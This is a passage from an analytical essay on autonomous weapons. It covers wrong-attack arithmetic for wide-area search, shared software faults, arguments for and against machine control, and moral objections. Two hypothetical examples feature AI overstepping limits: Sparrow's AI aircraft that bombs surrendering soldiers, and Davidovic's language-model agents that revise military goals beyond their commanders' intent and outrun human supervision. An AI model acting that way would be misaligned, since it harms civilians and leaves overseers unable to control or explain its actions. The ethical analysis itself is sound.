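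If engineers keep that sensor and raise the threshold until p reaches 0.0002, r falls to about 0.08 on this curve. The weapon could then search 10,000 square kilometres with the original 9.5 per cent risk of a wrong attack, but it would miss more than nine out of ten targets. Real sensors will not follow the curve exactly. Still, a hundredfold reduction in errors would have to come mainly from better sensing or a second check, because a stricter threshold alone would leave the weapon nearly useless.

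People also have to impose the limit on wrong attacks deliberately. When Kish and colleagues left out this limit and let the threshold vary during the flight, the best schedule made the munition less selective as its time ran out. An unused munition has no value in their model, so near the end the best choice is to attack almost anything, which they call a "go for broke" tactic.

### Where the assumptions fail

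The formulas make three assumptions that do not hold in war: the weapon encounters each lookalike once, p is the same everywhere, and one mistake does not make another more likely.

A loitering weapon may pass over the same lorry ten times. If it has an independent 2 per cent chance of a mistake on each pass, the chance that it attacks the lorry is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18 per cent. The expected number of wrong attacks over 100 square kilometres rises from 0.1 to about 0.9. But if the weapon classifies the lorry by its shape, which does not change, the extra passes may add very little risk.

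A munition can also make fewer mistakes if it attacks only when another one independently confirms the target. In the example, p falls to 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 and r to 0.81, which cuts the wrong share from 53 per cent to about 2 per cent. Jacques simulated pairs of munitions that worked this way. Where false alarms were common, their chance of destroying the target rose from 14 to 38 per cent. Where false alarms were rare and the warhead was powerful, it fell from 72 to 70 per cent, because the pair sometimes failed to confirm a real target.

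That is a substantial point in favour of better machines, but the gain depends on the second opinion being independent of the first. In Jacques's example, a munition attacks 10 per cent of non-targets on average, but it mistakes some types of object for targets more often than others. If one munition has already mistaken an object for a target, the object is probably one of the types more often mistaken, and the chance that a second munition makes the same mistake rises to 14.5 per cent. Jacques recommends that munitions approach from different directions to make their errors less alike.

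Because civilians move, the length of the search matters as well as the area. Suppose a weapon watches one stretch of road and ten lookalike lorries drive past every hour. In twelve hours it examines 120 of them. If p is 0.02, it attacks 2.4 of them on average, even though the area has not grown. Kish and colleagues let the density of lookalikes vary during the flight, so planners could allow for a known rush hour, but not for families who flee along a road that was empty when the staff set the search area.

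The enemy will also try to change these numbers with decoys, which add lookalikes, and camouflage, which makes real targets harder to recognise. If camouflage halves r to 0.45, the number of wrong attacks stays the same, but their share of all attacks rises from 53 to 69 per cent. An attack on a decoy may only waste a munition, but it could also hurt people if the enemy has put the decoy next to a house.

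Terrain affects p itself. Blanchard and Bruun list failure in unfamiliar environments as a known limit of military AI. The analyst Gregory Allen warns that training data must closely resemble operational conditions. Kayser and Pletsch (2023) quote him in *Increasing complexity*, a report for PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that supports a treaty. A larger area is more likely to include terrain that differs from the training data. Suppose p is 0.02 across nine-tenths of an area and 0.2 in an industrial district that makes up the rest. The average rises to 0.038, and the district accounts for more than half of the wrong attacks even if lookalikes are no denser there than elsewhere.

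The software's confidence score is a poor warning of such failures. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes an experiment with neural networks that generally identified objects about as well as people did. When shown images that looked to people like static or wavy lines, the networks identified them as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. The experiment shows that software can give an absurd answer a high confidence score, but the networks are more than a decade old, so the result can't be used to estimate how often a current weapon would fail.

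Testing can reduce the uncertainty about p, but testers need far more trials to show that p is very low. If a weapon makes no mistakes in n independent trials, they can be 95 per cent confident only that p is below about 3/n. They need about 150 flawless encounters with lookalikes to show that p is below 0.02, and about 15,000 to show that it is below 0.0002. The trials also have to represent the place where the weapon will operate, since testers can learn little about the industrial district from a thousand successes in open country.

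### One fault in every weapon

Identical weapons usually run identical software, so a fault in one is likely to be in all of them. Scharre gives the example of eight American F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific. Their onboard computers all shut down as they crossed the international date line, and the air force nearly lost the aircraft. Testers had not found the fault, although the date line was well known.

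A shared fault can leave the average number of errors unchanged while making the worst case much worse. Suppose the software works perfectly in 98 per cent of operations, but in the other 2 per cent an unforeseen condition makes every weapon attack every lookalike. The average p is still 0.02, and the expected number of wrong attacks over 10,000 square kilometres is still ten. But most operations now produce no wrong attacks, while one in fifty produces 500 if the weapons have enough ammunition. A commander could see dozens of operations without an error before the fault first appears.

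Scharre thinks people are safer in this respect because they tend to make different mistakes, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same error at the same moment. He is probably right about thousands of soldiers, but people who share a faulty procedure or a false picture of the battlefield can also fail together, as the Patriot crews did in US Central Command's account of the F/A-18 shootdown.

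### The damage before anyone can intervene

Scharre's measure of operational risk combines the size of the area with the time it takes to stop a failing weapon. A weapon's "damage potential" is the harm it could do after it starts to fail and before a person could correct it. That depends on what the weapon fires, what kind of target it attacks, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long a correction takes. For a whole fleet, commanders have to add up the damage potential of every weapon of the same type in operation.

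He compares the Harpy with HARM, an American missile that flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that an operator has chosen. The version of the Harpy he describes can search for more than two and a half hours. If the same fault made both weapons mistake civilian objects for enemy radars, the Harpy would have far more opportunity to find such an object. Operators might also be unable to recall Harpies already in the air. Each Harpy can still destroy only one object, whereas a reusable drone with several missiles could keep attacking until it had used them all.

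Scharre also considers a drone that searches just as widely but needs a person's approval for each shot. If its software began to fail, that person could refuse the next attack. The important area is therefore the one where a weapon may fire without approval, which can be much smaller than the area it searches.

Correcting a fault quickly can prevent many wrong attacks. Suppose 100 single-use munitions each search 50 square kilometres an hour, with the same density of lookalikes as before, and a shared fault makes them attack every lookalike they meet. In ten minutes each can search 8.3 square kilometres, and about 34 will have attacked a lookalike. After half an hour, about 71 will have done so. An order to stop after ten minutes would therefore prevent more than half of the wrong attacks expected within the half-hour, provided that someone has noticed the fault and the munitions can still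 receive the order.

Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon may fail less often than one under human control. But he claims that its failures can do more damage, so a low failure rate alone does not show that it is less dangerous. Limiting the weapon to a smaller area, less time or fewer shots would reduce the damage a failure could do.

### Large areas with few civilians

Defenders of machine control can reply that square kilometres are the wrong unit. They are right under the formula, because the number of wrong attacks depends on αA, the number of lookalikes in the area, and not on A alone. If a desert has one lookalike per 2,000 square kilometres, a weapon that searches 10,000 square kilometres of it will pass five, as many as in the original 100 square kilometres, and the risk of a wrong attack is again 9.5 per cent. Jacques similarly argues that searching for a Scud missile launcher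 in a desert would involve far fewer false attacks than searching for a command van near a motorway junction.

Scharre also wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons could probably be used lawfully against military vehicles, or where there are no civilians, such as under the sea, if people restricted them enough in time and space. An undersea weapon that hunts submarines will encounter few fishing boats at its depth. A ban on searching areas above a set number of square kilometres would rule out some of the safest uses but still allow a weapon to search a small, crowded market town.

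However, most attacks in an empty area can still be wrong. If real targets are also a hundred times scarcer in the desert than in the original example, 53 per cent of attacks are wrong again, though there are very few attacks in total. Commanders also need good reason to believe that the area will stay empty. Kayser and Pletsch argue that older air defences caused less concern partly because their users were beside them and could see when the surroundings changed. A munition over the open sea may have nobody within a hundred kilometres to see such changes. Shipping lanes, fishing grounds and air routes also concentrate civilians in places that look empty on average.

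The formula also counts attacks rather than deaths. The USS Vincennes killed 290 people in a single engagement when it mistakenly shot down an airliner. A weapon used at sea or in the air may encounter very few civilian objects, but any one of them may be carrying hundreds of people.

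## What is the case for machine control?

Defenders of autonomous weapons mostly argue that machines should be allowed to fire without approval when people would be too slow, out of contact or too few. They also argue that machines could spare civilians whom soldiers would kill, and that a state that gives up these weapons may lose to one that keeps them. These arguments justify very different amounts of autonomy.

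### Speed

In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Schmitt and Thurnher, two military lawyers at the US Naval War College, expected future combat to move too fast for human operators to keep up. Anderson and Waxman, in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gave the example of a warship under attack from several fast missiles at once.

Suppose a ship's radar stands 20 metres above the water and eight missiles approach together at a height of 5 metres. The curve of the Earth hides them until they are about 28 kilometres away (roughly 4.1 × (√20 + √5), with heights in metres). The radar and its software need 10 seconds to confirm the tracks. The ship's interceptors fly at 900 metres a second and have to hit each missile at least 2 kilometres from the ship. An interceptor takes 2.2 seconds to travel 2 kilometres, so the ship must launch it at least 2.2 seconds before the missile gets that close.

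| Event | Missiles at 300 m/s | Missiles at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles appear over the horizon | 0 s | 0 s |
| Radar confirms the tracks | 10 s | 10 s |
| Last useful moment to launch an interceptor | 84 s | 27 s |
| Impact, if nothing stops them | 93 s | 31 s |
| Time available for each of eight decisions | 9 s | 2 s |

An officer who takes 10 seconds to check and approve each target would launch in time against seven of the eight slower missiles, but against only one of the faster ones. Drones are much slower, but an enemy can send more of them. If a hundred drones come into view 10 kilometres away and fly at 50 metres a second, they arrive in 200 seconds, so the officer has at most 2 seconds to check and approve each one.

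However, the officer can approve all eight targets in a single decision, which also takes about 10 seconds and is fast enough even against the quicker missiles. This fails if more missiles keep arriving from other directions, or if the tracks may include an airliner and nobody has time to pick it out. An automatic defence may be the only one that works in the first case, but in the second it could shoot down the airliner.

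The deadline also exists only because the targets are flying at the ship. There is no such deadline for attacking a parked rocket launcher, although a commander may still want to hit it before it moves. *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* (Anderson and Waxman, 2017) argues that speed can protect civilians here too, since attacking a target sooner after identifying it leaves less time for civilians to come near. The paper cites Libya in 2011, where NATO's piloted aircraft were reportedly too slow and unable to stay overhead long enough to hit moving vehicles accurately in towns. NATO asked the United States for surveillance drones and then for armed ones. But people flew those drones and decided when to fire, so the example supports keeping an aircraft near the target for longer, which doesn't require an autonomous weapon.

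Speed therefore justifies automatic defence against missiles, shells and drones around a defended place for as long as an attack lasts. It may one day justify autonomous combat between aircraft over the open sea, which Anderson and Waxman think possible. It does not justify letting a weapon spend hours searching a district for people. Anderson and Waxman noted in 2013 that the same aircraft often fight other aircraft and attack the ground, so automation introduced for air combat may spread to weapons aimed at ground targets, where the time pressure is often much lower.

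### Jamming

Schmitt and Thurnher warn that a remotely controlled craft cannot work once it loses contact with its operator, and that an enemy can break that contact by jamming satellite communications or attacking them through computer networks. Anderson and Waxman describe one technical solution, which is to remove the link and have the weapon follow its own programming. This also removes one way for an enemy to hack it. Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?* reports that Ukrainian start-ups have built drones that users can program to carry out an attack even if the connection drops.

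A weapon that loses its link to its operator could return to base, continue towards a target that a person has already selected, or look for a new target by itself. Only a weapon that looks for a new target is autonomous in the sense used here. If a pilot locks a drone on to a tank a kilometre away and a jammer then cuts the video, the drone needs 36 seconds to reach the tank at 100 kilometres an hour. A civilian could walk into view in that time, but a person did choose the tank. Both sides in Ukraine also fly some drones on fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, though the cable's length limits their range.

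These solutions are of little use against mobile air defences far behind the front. No cable reaches that far, the link may fail for most of the flight, and the launchers may have moved by the time a weapon arrives. A weapon that searches for radars on its own has an advantage there. Its targets are military objects that can be located by their transmissions, as can many jammers.

But jamming also weakens the limits people place on the weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher note that an enemy can disrupt satellite navigation as well as communications, so unmanned aircraft should also carry inertial navigation, which estimates position from the aircraft's own movements. The errors in that estimate grow over time. After two hours without satellite signals, a cheap munition may be unable to locate the edge of its permitted area exactly, and with communications jammed, an order to return cannot reach it.

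The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the GGE, cites a Pentagon policy under which a weapon should complete its engagements within the time its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions from an operator. A weapon that has lost its link cannot request instructions, so it would have to stop. Jamming can justify a short search for objects that are military by nature, provided that the weapon shuts itself down on time and can reliably stay inside its area.

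### Numbers

Remotely controlled aircraft can need many people to operate. Schmitt and Thurnher cite an estimate of at least 55 for one Predator, a large American drone, including technicians and intelligence analysts. At that rate, a thousand aircraft would need at least 55,000 people. Small drones need far fewer, but an army that wants one in the air over every kilometre of a 1,000-kilometre front needs 1,000 pilots at any moment. Three shifts a day would require 3,000 pilots, plus replacements for those who are wounded or on leave. A country with a much smaller population than its enemy may not have enough people to spare.

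Most of that work is flying and searching, though, and software can do that without also deciding whether to fire. Anderson and Waxman observed in 2013 that automation already allowed one pilot to operate several unmanned aircraft. Suppose that the 1,000 drones fly themselves and ask for permission when they find a possible target. If each drone finds one every two hours, the force receives 500 requests an hour. If an officer needs two minutes for each request, 17 officers on duty can handle them, or about 50 over three shifts. The army would then need about 50 officers instead of 3,000 pilots, and a person would still approve every attack.

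This arrangement's weakness is that requests do not arrive evenly. If the enemy launches an offensive and every drone finds a target within the same ten minutes, the army would need 200 officers to give each request two minutes. The 17 on duty would have about 10 seconds for each, barely enough to look at the picture. They could let most of the targets go or approve requests without really checking them. If the enemy is also jamming the front, the requests may not arrive at all.

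The best case for autonomy over a wide area combines these problems. A small army faces an armoured assault across land that civilians have left. Its pilots have lost contact with their drones, and it has too few soldiers to hold the line without them. If the drones have to wait for approval, the enemy may break through and occupy the towns behind the front. The army then has a serious argument for letting the drones attack armoured vehicles within a defined strip of land for an hour or two. This argument holds only if the civilians have really left and the drones can reliably recognise armoured vehicles. It does not extend to infantry, who may be trying to surrender, or to the towns.

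### Protecting civilians

The most ambitious argument is that machines could obey the law of war better than soldiers do. Its best-known defender is Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose work the US Army partly funded. His argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* starts from the fact that a machine does not need to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who is unsure about an approaching car may shoot because waiting could be fatal. A commander can let a robot wait, accepting that it may be destroyed if the car contains a bomb.

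Arkin adds that a machine feels no fear, and no anger when a comrade dies. He thinks the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner partly because its crew ignored evidence that contradicted their expectations, a failing that a machine need not share. In time, a machine could carry better sensors than human eyes and combine information from more sources before firing. Robots that serve alongside soldiers could also record and report violations by their own side.

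His main evidence about soldiers comes from a survey that the US Army Surgeon General's office published in 2006. About 10 per cent of the American soldiers and marines it surveyed in Iraq said they had needlessly damaged property or had hit or kicked a civilian. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels. Seventeen per cent thought that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

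Those figures are alarming, and people probably under-report their own misconduct. But the survey does not measure how often troops shot the wrong person, which we would need to know to compare them with machines. A robot also would not help much where civilians die because a commander wants them dead. Arkin's own list of reasons why people kill civilians includes ethnic cleansing, punishment and a belief that the killing is useful. A soldier may refuse an order to fire on a village, but a robot would refuse only if someone had programmed it to, and Arkin acknowledges that armed forces may be reluctant to give robots a right to refuse.

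In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin places heavy conditions on his case. He writes that such robots should work alongside soldiers in narrow, bounded situations, that armed forces should introduce them gradually, and that they must follow the law better than people do. He thinks engineers can eventually meet that standard, "but not soon and not easily". His laboratory had tested only a prototype in simulation. The unsolved problems he lists include telling combatants from civilians and recognising people who are out of the fight, such as the wounded. He supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards, and said he would not oppose a ban if international society wanted one. If robots did follow the law better than people, however, he believes there might be a moral duty to use them.

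These conditions are in tension with the evidence. The survey covers troops fighting insurgents among civilians in Iraq, but Arkin says that his robots are not meant for such conflicts in the short term and expects them to be more suitable for wars between states. The evidence of human failure is therefore strongest in the kind of war for which he thinks the machines are least ready. He may still be right about the long run, but the Iraq survey is little help in judging how soldiers would compare with a machine that attacks tanks in open country.

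Some of the benefits also come from keeping soldiers out of physical danger, which is possible while still leaving decisions to them. A remotely controlled robot can wait at the checkpoint just as well as an autonomous one. The American paper of 2018 similarly says that robots that scout ahead of a patrol give troops more time before they have to fire. Remote control removes operators' fear for their own lives, but they can still be angry, careless or indifferent to people they see only on a screen, and Arkin notes that abuses have occurred with human operators in charge of drones.

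The same paper lists five ways in which new technology could reduce harm to civilians:

- mechanisms that make a weapon destroy or disable itself
- better awareness of where civilians are
- better predictions of a weapon's effects
- automated identification and engagement of targets
- less need to fire immediately in self-defence

Only automated identification and engagement directly concerns machines that find and attack targets, and most of the examples given for it are precision weapons. One is the handful of laser-guided bombs that destroyed the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam after it had survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years. Another is a missile meant to deliver a 10-pound warhead within a metre of its target. A person chooses the target in both cases. These examples are good evidence that accurate weapons can spare civilians, but not that a machine should choose the target.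 A closer example is the CBU-105, a bomb whose submunitions use sensors to find armoured vehicles.

The United States' *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) recognises this difference by treating weapons that engage targets the commander did not know about at activation as a separate use of autonomy. An earlier US paper, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), says the key issue is that machines should help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. That is a sensible engineering aim, but it protects civilians only as far as those intentions do.

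Anderson and Waxman suggest a way to use machines that cannot weigh civilian harm. A commander could set the weapon not to fire if it detects any civilian at all, which is stricter than the law requires. It would then hardly ever fire in a crowded city, but it could be useful in a desert. But the rule depends on detection. If the software detects a lone civilian 95 per cent of the time, the weapon still fires in one out of 20 such cases. The software may miss far more people when they are inside a building or under the canvas of a lorry.

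Detecting a person is also easier than establishing whether that person is a lawful target. Cook (2019), in *Taming Killer Robots*, describes Human Rights Watch's argument that many fighters wear no uniform, so soldiers can recognise them only by their conduct and apparent intentions. The philosopher Robert Sparrow raises similar objections in *Robots and respect*, his reply to Arkin, where he discusses the limits of machine perception and the role of context in judging a target. He endorses the suggestion of confining such weapons to narrow roles, but still concludes that the moral case against them is strong enough to support a prohibition.

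Defenders reply that these objections focus on the hardest cases. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics define autonomous weapons too broadly and overlook how armed forces are actually developing and using them. *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), from the American think tank CNAS, argues that it makes little sense to ban a weapon based on the technology available at the time, and raises the possibility that sensors that help self-driving cars avoid pedestrians could also help weapons. Such sensors could help a weapon detect people. But a car should avoid every pedestrian and can usually brake when in doubt, while a weapon that attacks people must distinguish those it may kill from those it may not, and some of them will be trying to deceive it.

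Whether machines would do better is partly an empirical question, and Arkin calls his claim a testable hypothesis. Researchers could show soldiers and software the same scenes, including decoys, wounded fighters and farmers with tools, and compare how often each would attack wrongly. Anderson and Waxman would accept either result, because they think rules should be based on weapons' effects, with no built-in preference for people over machines. On the evidence so far, protecting civilians justifies research, precision guidance and autonomous weapons with a proven record in a narrow task, but not yet weapons that select people as targets where civilians live.

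Russia has used the argument without such conditions. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that these weapons could significantly reduce harm under IHL and that he saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. He called human control important but wanted each state to choose the form and methods of that control. He gave no data or examples. Austria warned at the same meeting that many different national approaches could undermine the application of international law. Arkin's case depends on evidence that the machines perform better than people, and a state that sets its own standard and publishes no results has not provided that evidence.

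### Deterrence

Even a government that dislikes these weapons may fear being without them. Anderson and Waxman imagine a foreign manufacturer selling a weapon for urban combat that attacks anything that is firing and probably hostile, but cannot take account of nearby civilians. Such a weapon would be much easier to build than a lawful one. The United States and its allies would refuse to use it, but they might have to fight an enemy who had bought it.

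Schmitt and Thurnher describe combat as a cycle in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. The side that completes the cycle faster can keep acting before its enemy reacts, so they think a force without fully autonomous weapons would inevitably lose the initiative. They consider it irresponsible to give up these weapons before states fully understand them.

A treaty might not remove that fear. CNAS (2015) expected some states to continue developing autonomous weapons even if a ban was largely successful. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because a drone that waits for approval can look identical to one that does not, and a software update may be enough to turn one into the other. A state that complied could therefore discover during a war that its enemy had broken the treaty.

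This is a serious worry, but copying an enemy's weapon is only one way to defeat it. In Anderson and Waxman's example, the United States needs a defence fast enough to destroy the incoming machines, which the argument from speed already supports. Firing indiscriminately into the same city would not protect its soldiers from those machines. An attacker may also hold back because it expects to lose to artillery, mines and drones that people control. And fear of cheating is not enough reason to reject a ban, since states have banned chemical and biological weapons despite the same fear. Defenders of machine control can reply that autonomy may be more useful in battle than poison gas, in which case a state that gave it up would lose more.

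A government could compromise by developing an autonomous mode and keeping it switched off until an enemy used one. The government would still learn what such weapons can do and how to defend against them. But a mode held in reserve may end up being used anyway, as Patriot's automatic mode was in 1991, so the government would have to test it as thoroughly as if it expected to use it on the first day of a war.

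Deterrence gives states good reason to research autonomous weapons and to field automatic defences. It would justify weapons that search a wide area only if an enemy who had them would gain an advantage that no other weapon could offset, and combat has so far provided little evidence of that. Even then, the argument would apply first to weapons that target tanks, ships and air defences, whose loss could decide a war. Anderson and Waxman, who oppose a ban, write in The New Republic's *Armed Robots* that the United States has never had an interest in robot soldiers that chase down human enemies.

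## Is it wrong even if the machine makes fewer mistakes?

Arkin's case for machine control depends on robots one day making fewer mistakes than soldiers. Some philosophers think these weapons would be wrong even then. They argue that we could not fairly blame anyone for a machine's wrongful killings, that killing people by machine violates their dignity, and that a machine cannot kill for the right reasons. These objections apply to different weapons, and a larger area strengthens some of them more than others.

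### The responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under the control of an artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine makes no targeting error. It recognises the surrender and attacks anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom we should try instead, and his argument runs as follows:

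1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. If the weapon is autonomous enough, neither its programmers, nor the commander, nor the machine can justly bear that responsibility.
3. So an army may not use such a weapon.

Sparrow bases the first premise on what we owe an enemy. He writes that if nobody is responsible for the decision to kill people, we treat those people like vermin. He adds that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that every war includes accidents for which nobody is to blame, so he objects only to weapons that typically make it impossible to find a responsible person.

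To support the second premise, he considers each candidate for blame. The programmers may have warned buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the buyers accept the risk. A machine that learns from experience may also act in ways its programmers could not predict or control, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander never ordered an attack on prisoners, and the more the machine chooses for itself, the less the commander's orders determine what it does.

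The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow thinks that we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and that punishment requires real suffering. He doubts that any machine will ever suffer. If one did, we would have to care about its death as we do about a soldier's, so sending it to war in the soldier's place would bring no moral gain. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes this and proposes a functional kind of "machine guilt". A loitering munition has nothing like this, and it destroys itself in the attack.

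The philosopher Andreas Matthias had already named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004. Sparrow's version is narrower than it may seem, because he was worried about future machines with something like beliefs and values of their own, which they could revise. He concluded that existing autonomous weapons were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. A munition with a fixed target profile for tanks does not choose its own ends, however far it flies.

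### What a commander answers for

The most common reply, which Sparrow himself considers, is that commanders answer for the risks they knowingly accept. An officer who orders artillery fire knows that some shells will land off target and remains responsible when they do. But Sparrow finds it odd to treat a "smart" weapon, which is supposed to be more reliable than a shell, as if its choice of target were just another kind of inaccuracy.

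That answer is not very convincing. Blame depends on whether the officer could have foreseen and avoided the danger, and it makes little difference whether the danger came from the wind or from software.

Sparrow also compares these machines to child soldiers, who can act independently but do not fully understand the moral meaning of what they do. He thinks that when children kill in war, nobody is really in control. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same case. They argue that Joseph Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings carried out by children whom his Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed. It is negligent to give a dangerous tool to someone who is not competent to use it, such as a car to a learner driver who will drive it alone. By the same reasoning, the officers and politicians who send out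 an incompetent machine are responsible for the people it wrongly kills.

MacIntosh (2017) argues that deploying a robot is ethically not much different from deploying a soldier, since in both cases we rely on an agent we do not directly control. But a soldier, unlike a robot, can stand trial for a crime, and the dispute is about what to do when the killer cannot be tried.

The size of the area affects what a commander can foresee. An officer who sends a munition over a road that scouts have watched all morning can foresee most of what it might hit. If it hits a school bus that the scouts had reported, the officer is plainly to blame. An officer who activates weapons over 10,000 square kilometres cannot foresee who the victims will be, only that there will probably be some. The illustrative weapon described earlier would make ten wrong attacks on average.

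So the officer with the larger area is responsible for accepting an error rate, not for choosing a victim. If the officer knew the rate was too high, it is fair to blame them. If the officer did not know the rate because nobody had tested the weapon in that terrain, using it was negligent. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia-style overview, similarly suggests that the operator is a better candidate for blame than the weapon, but acknowledges that this can seem unfair when the machine behaves unpredictably. Blame is hard to assign when the rate was low, everyone took reasonable precautions, and the weapon still killed a civilian.

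Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check" for such cases, in which a person of high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. The relatives would then at least know who had accepted responsibility, and the signatory would have a strong motive to be careful. However, agreeing to take the blame does not make someone blameworthy. The larger the area, the less the signatory knows about what they are signing for. A general might accept responsibility for an hour of operation over one road but refuse it for a month over a province, and that refusal would be a good reason not to launch.

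*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) counts it as a benefit of the gap if fewer people carry moral guilt for killing. That may relieve soldiers, but it does not help the relatives of the dead.

### How much error is acceptable

Simpson and Müller answer the hard case by comparing weapons with other things that engineers build. Each has a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability it ought to achieve. If someone drives a 7-ton lorry over a bridge with a 5-ton limit and the bridge collapses, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if it collapses because the river rises to a level expected once in 300 years, beyond anything the bridge had to withstand, nobody is to blame, because a stronger bridge would have used resources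 that could do more good elsewhere.

For some products, a single failure is not enough to judge whether the product is acceptable. The malaria drug mefloquine, for example, can cause hallucinations. Regulators need to know how often this happens across many patients and how well the drug protects them. The company may owe an injured patient compensation even if it did nothing wrong by selling the drug.

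For weapons, this means public authorities set the acceptable error rate, engineers build to it, and commanders use the weapon only in the conditions it was designed for. Simpson and Müller accept that even if they all do their jobs, some civilians may die without anyone being to blame. They give the example of a weapon that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. The weapon in the earlier example would fall far short of that standard, since 53 per cent of its attacks were on lookalikes.

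Civilians in a war zone never agreed to live under an autonomous weapon, unlike drivers, who benefit from a bridge and choose to cross it. Simpson and Müller therefore require that the weapon pose less risk to the other side's civilians than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as technology allows. They compare the weapon to a dam above a valley that floods. The dam adds the danger that it could burst, but the villagers still benefit if they are less likely to drown than before.

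Simpson and Müller do not think a lower total number of deaths is enough to justify a policy. They borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy cuts everyone's risk to 1 in a million, which leaves 20 expected deaths. Another cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, which leaves 11. The second policy saves more lives, but it cannot be justified to the million people it makes five times as likely to die as before. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons need not have this flaw, because everyone is safer if soldiers stay at home and the weapons are more accurate than the soldiers were.

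Covering a larger area can reintroduce the flaw. Suppose that 20,000 civilians live near a front and 80,000 live farther back, where human troops rarely attack. Suppose also that an army replaces those troops with a more accurate weapon that searches both zones.

| Where civilians live | Number | Risk from human troops | Risk from the weapon | Expected deaths, troops | Expected deaths, weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
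| Near the front | 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 20 | 5 |
| Farther back | 80,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Total | 100,000 | | | 20.8 | 9 |

The weapon more than halves total deaths, so it is an improvement if we only count lives. But the people farther back are five times more likely to die than before, and saving lives at the front does not justify that added risk to them. The army could reply that without the weapon it would have bombed the rear anyway. If that is true, the estimate of deaths in the rear without the weapon is too low, and the weapon may reduce deaths there too. Either way, the army has to compare the risks in each part of the area, not only the average.

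Simpson and Müller say that whether these weapons would lower the risk is a deep and difficult question. They think some could, most obviously in air combat, under water, in space and on nearly uninhabited land. In 2015 they also suggested weapons that would patrol the border of eastern Ukraine for Russian armour and artillery. They do not claim that a weapon that meets their conditions is acceptable overall, since it might still, for example, make governments too ready to go to war.

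### Software that interprets its orders

Some newer software is closer to the machines Sparrow had in mind. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) discusses agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Such an agent takes a goal in plain language, plans the steps, uses other tools to carry them out, checks the results and repeats until it reaches the goal. A commander might tell it that a hostage is probably in one of several trucks and ask it to find out which. The agent decides which sensors to use, which conflicting reports to believe and when it has enough evidence. If ordered to maintain air superiority over "sector 7", it could set itself smaller goals and rearrange them whenever a new radar track appeared.

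Davidovic proposes, as a minimum standard, that human judgement must be a key part of the explanation of why one target was hit and not another. She argues that these agents fail this standard when armies use them to combine battlefield data, even if an officer approves the strike, because the agent has already selected what the officer will see. Sparrow made a similar point in 2007 about fighter pilots who rely on software to identify hostile aircraft.

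One objection is that developers exercise human judgement when they test the agent. Davidovic answers that an agent that has a memory and revises its plans as it goes ends up too far from anything its developers or commander intended. Another objection is that people could supervise the agent. She replies that no person could follow so many decisions in real time, so the supervisor would need another AI tool, which would also have to interpret what it saw.

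She acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents. Her evidence that they are coming includes a January 2026 US Department of Defense strategy that calls for agents in everything from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks. Her argument is about how the technology would affect human judgement, and she does not measure how often it would fail.

Simpson and Müller's reply still holds on blame. A commander who puts a region under the control of software that nobody can explain is negligent and should answer for the result. But Sparrow thought relatives were owed both a name and a reason, and here they might get only the name. This problem grows with the area, because a vague order covering a large region leaves more for the agent to decide. It hardly arises for a munition with a fixed profile, since investigators can establish what the profile was and who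 approved it.

### The dignity argument

The dignity argument would remain even if someone took full responsibility for every death. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, bases the case for a ban on human rights and humanitarian principles, and holds that people and states have a duty, in peace and in war, not to give a machine the authority to start using lethal force on its own. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, imagines machines that clearly choose targets better than people and could save many lives, and still concludes that the rights to life and dignity forbid full autonomy.

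In outline, the argument is:

1. Killing a person respects their dignity only if whoever or whatever decides on it can understand what a human life is.
2. A machine cannot understand that.
3. So a machine that decides to kill a person violates that person's dignity, however accurate it is.

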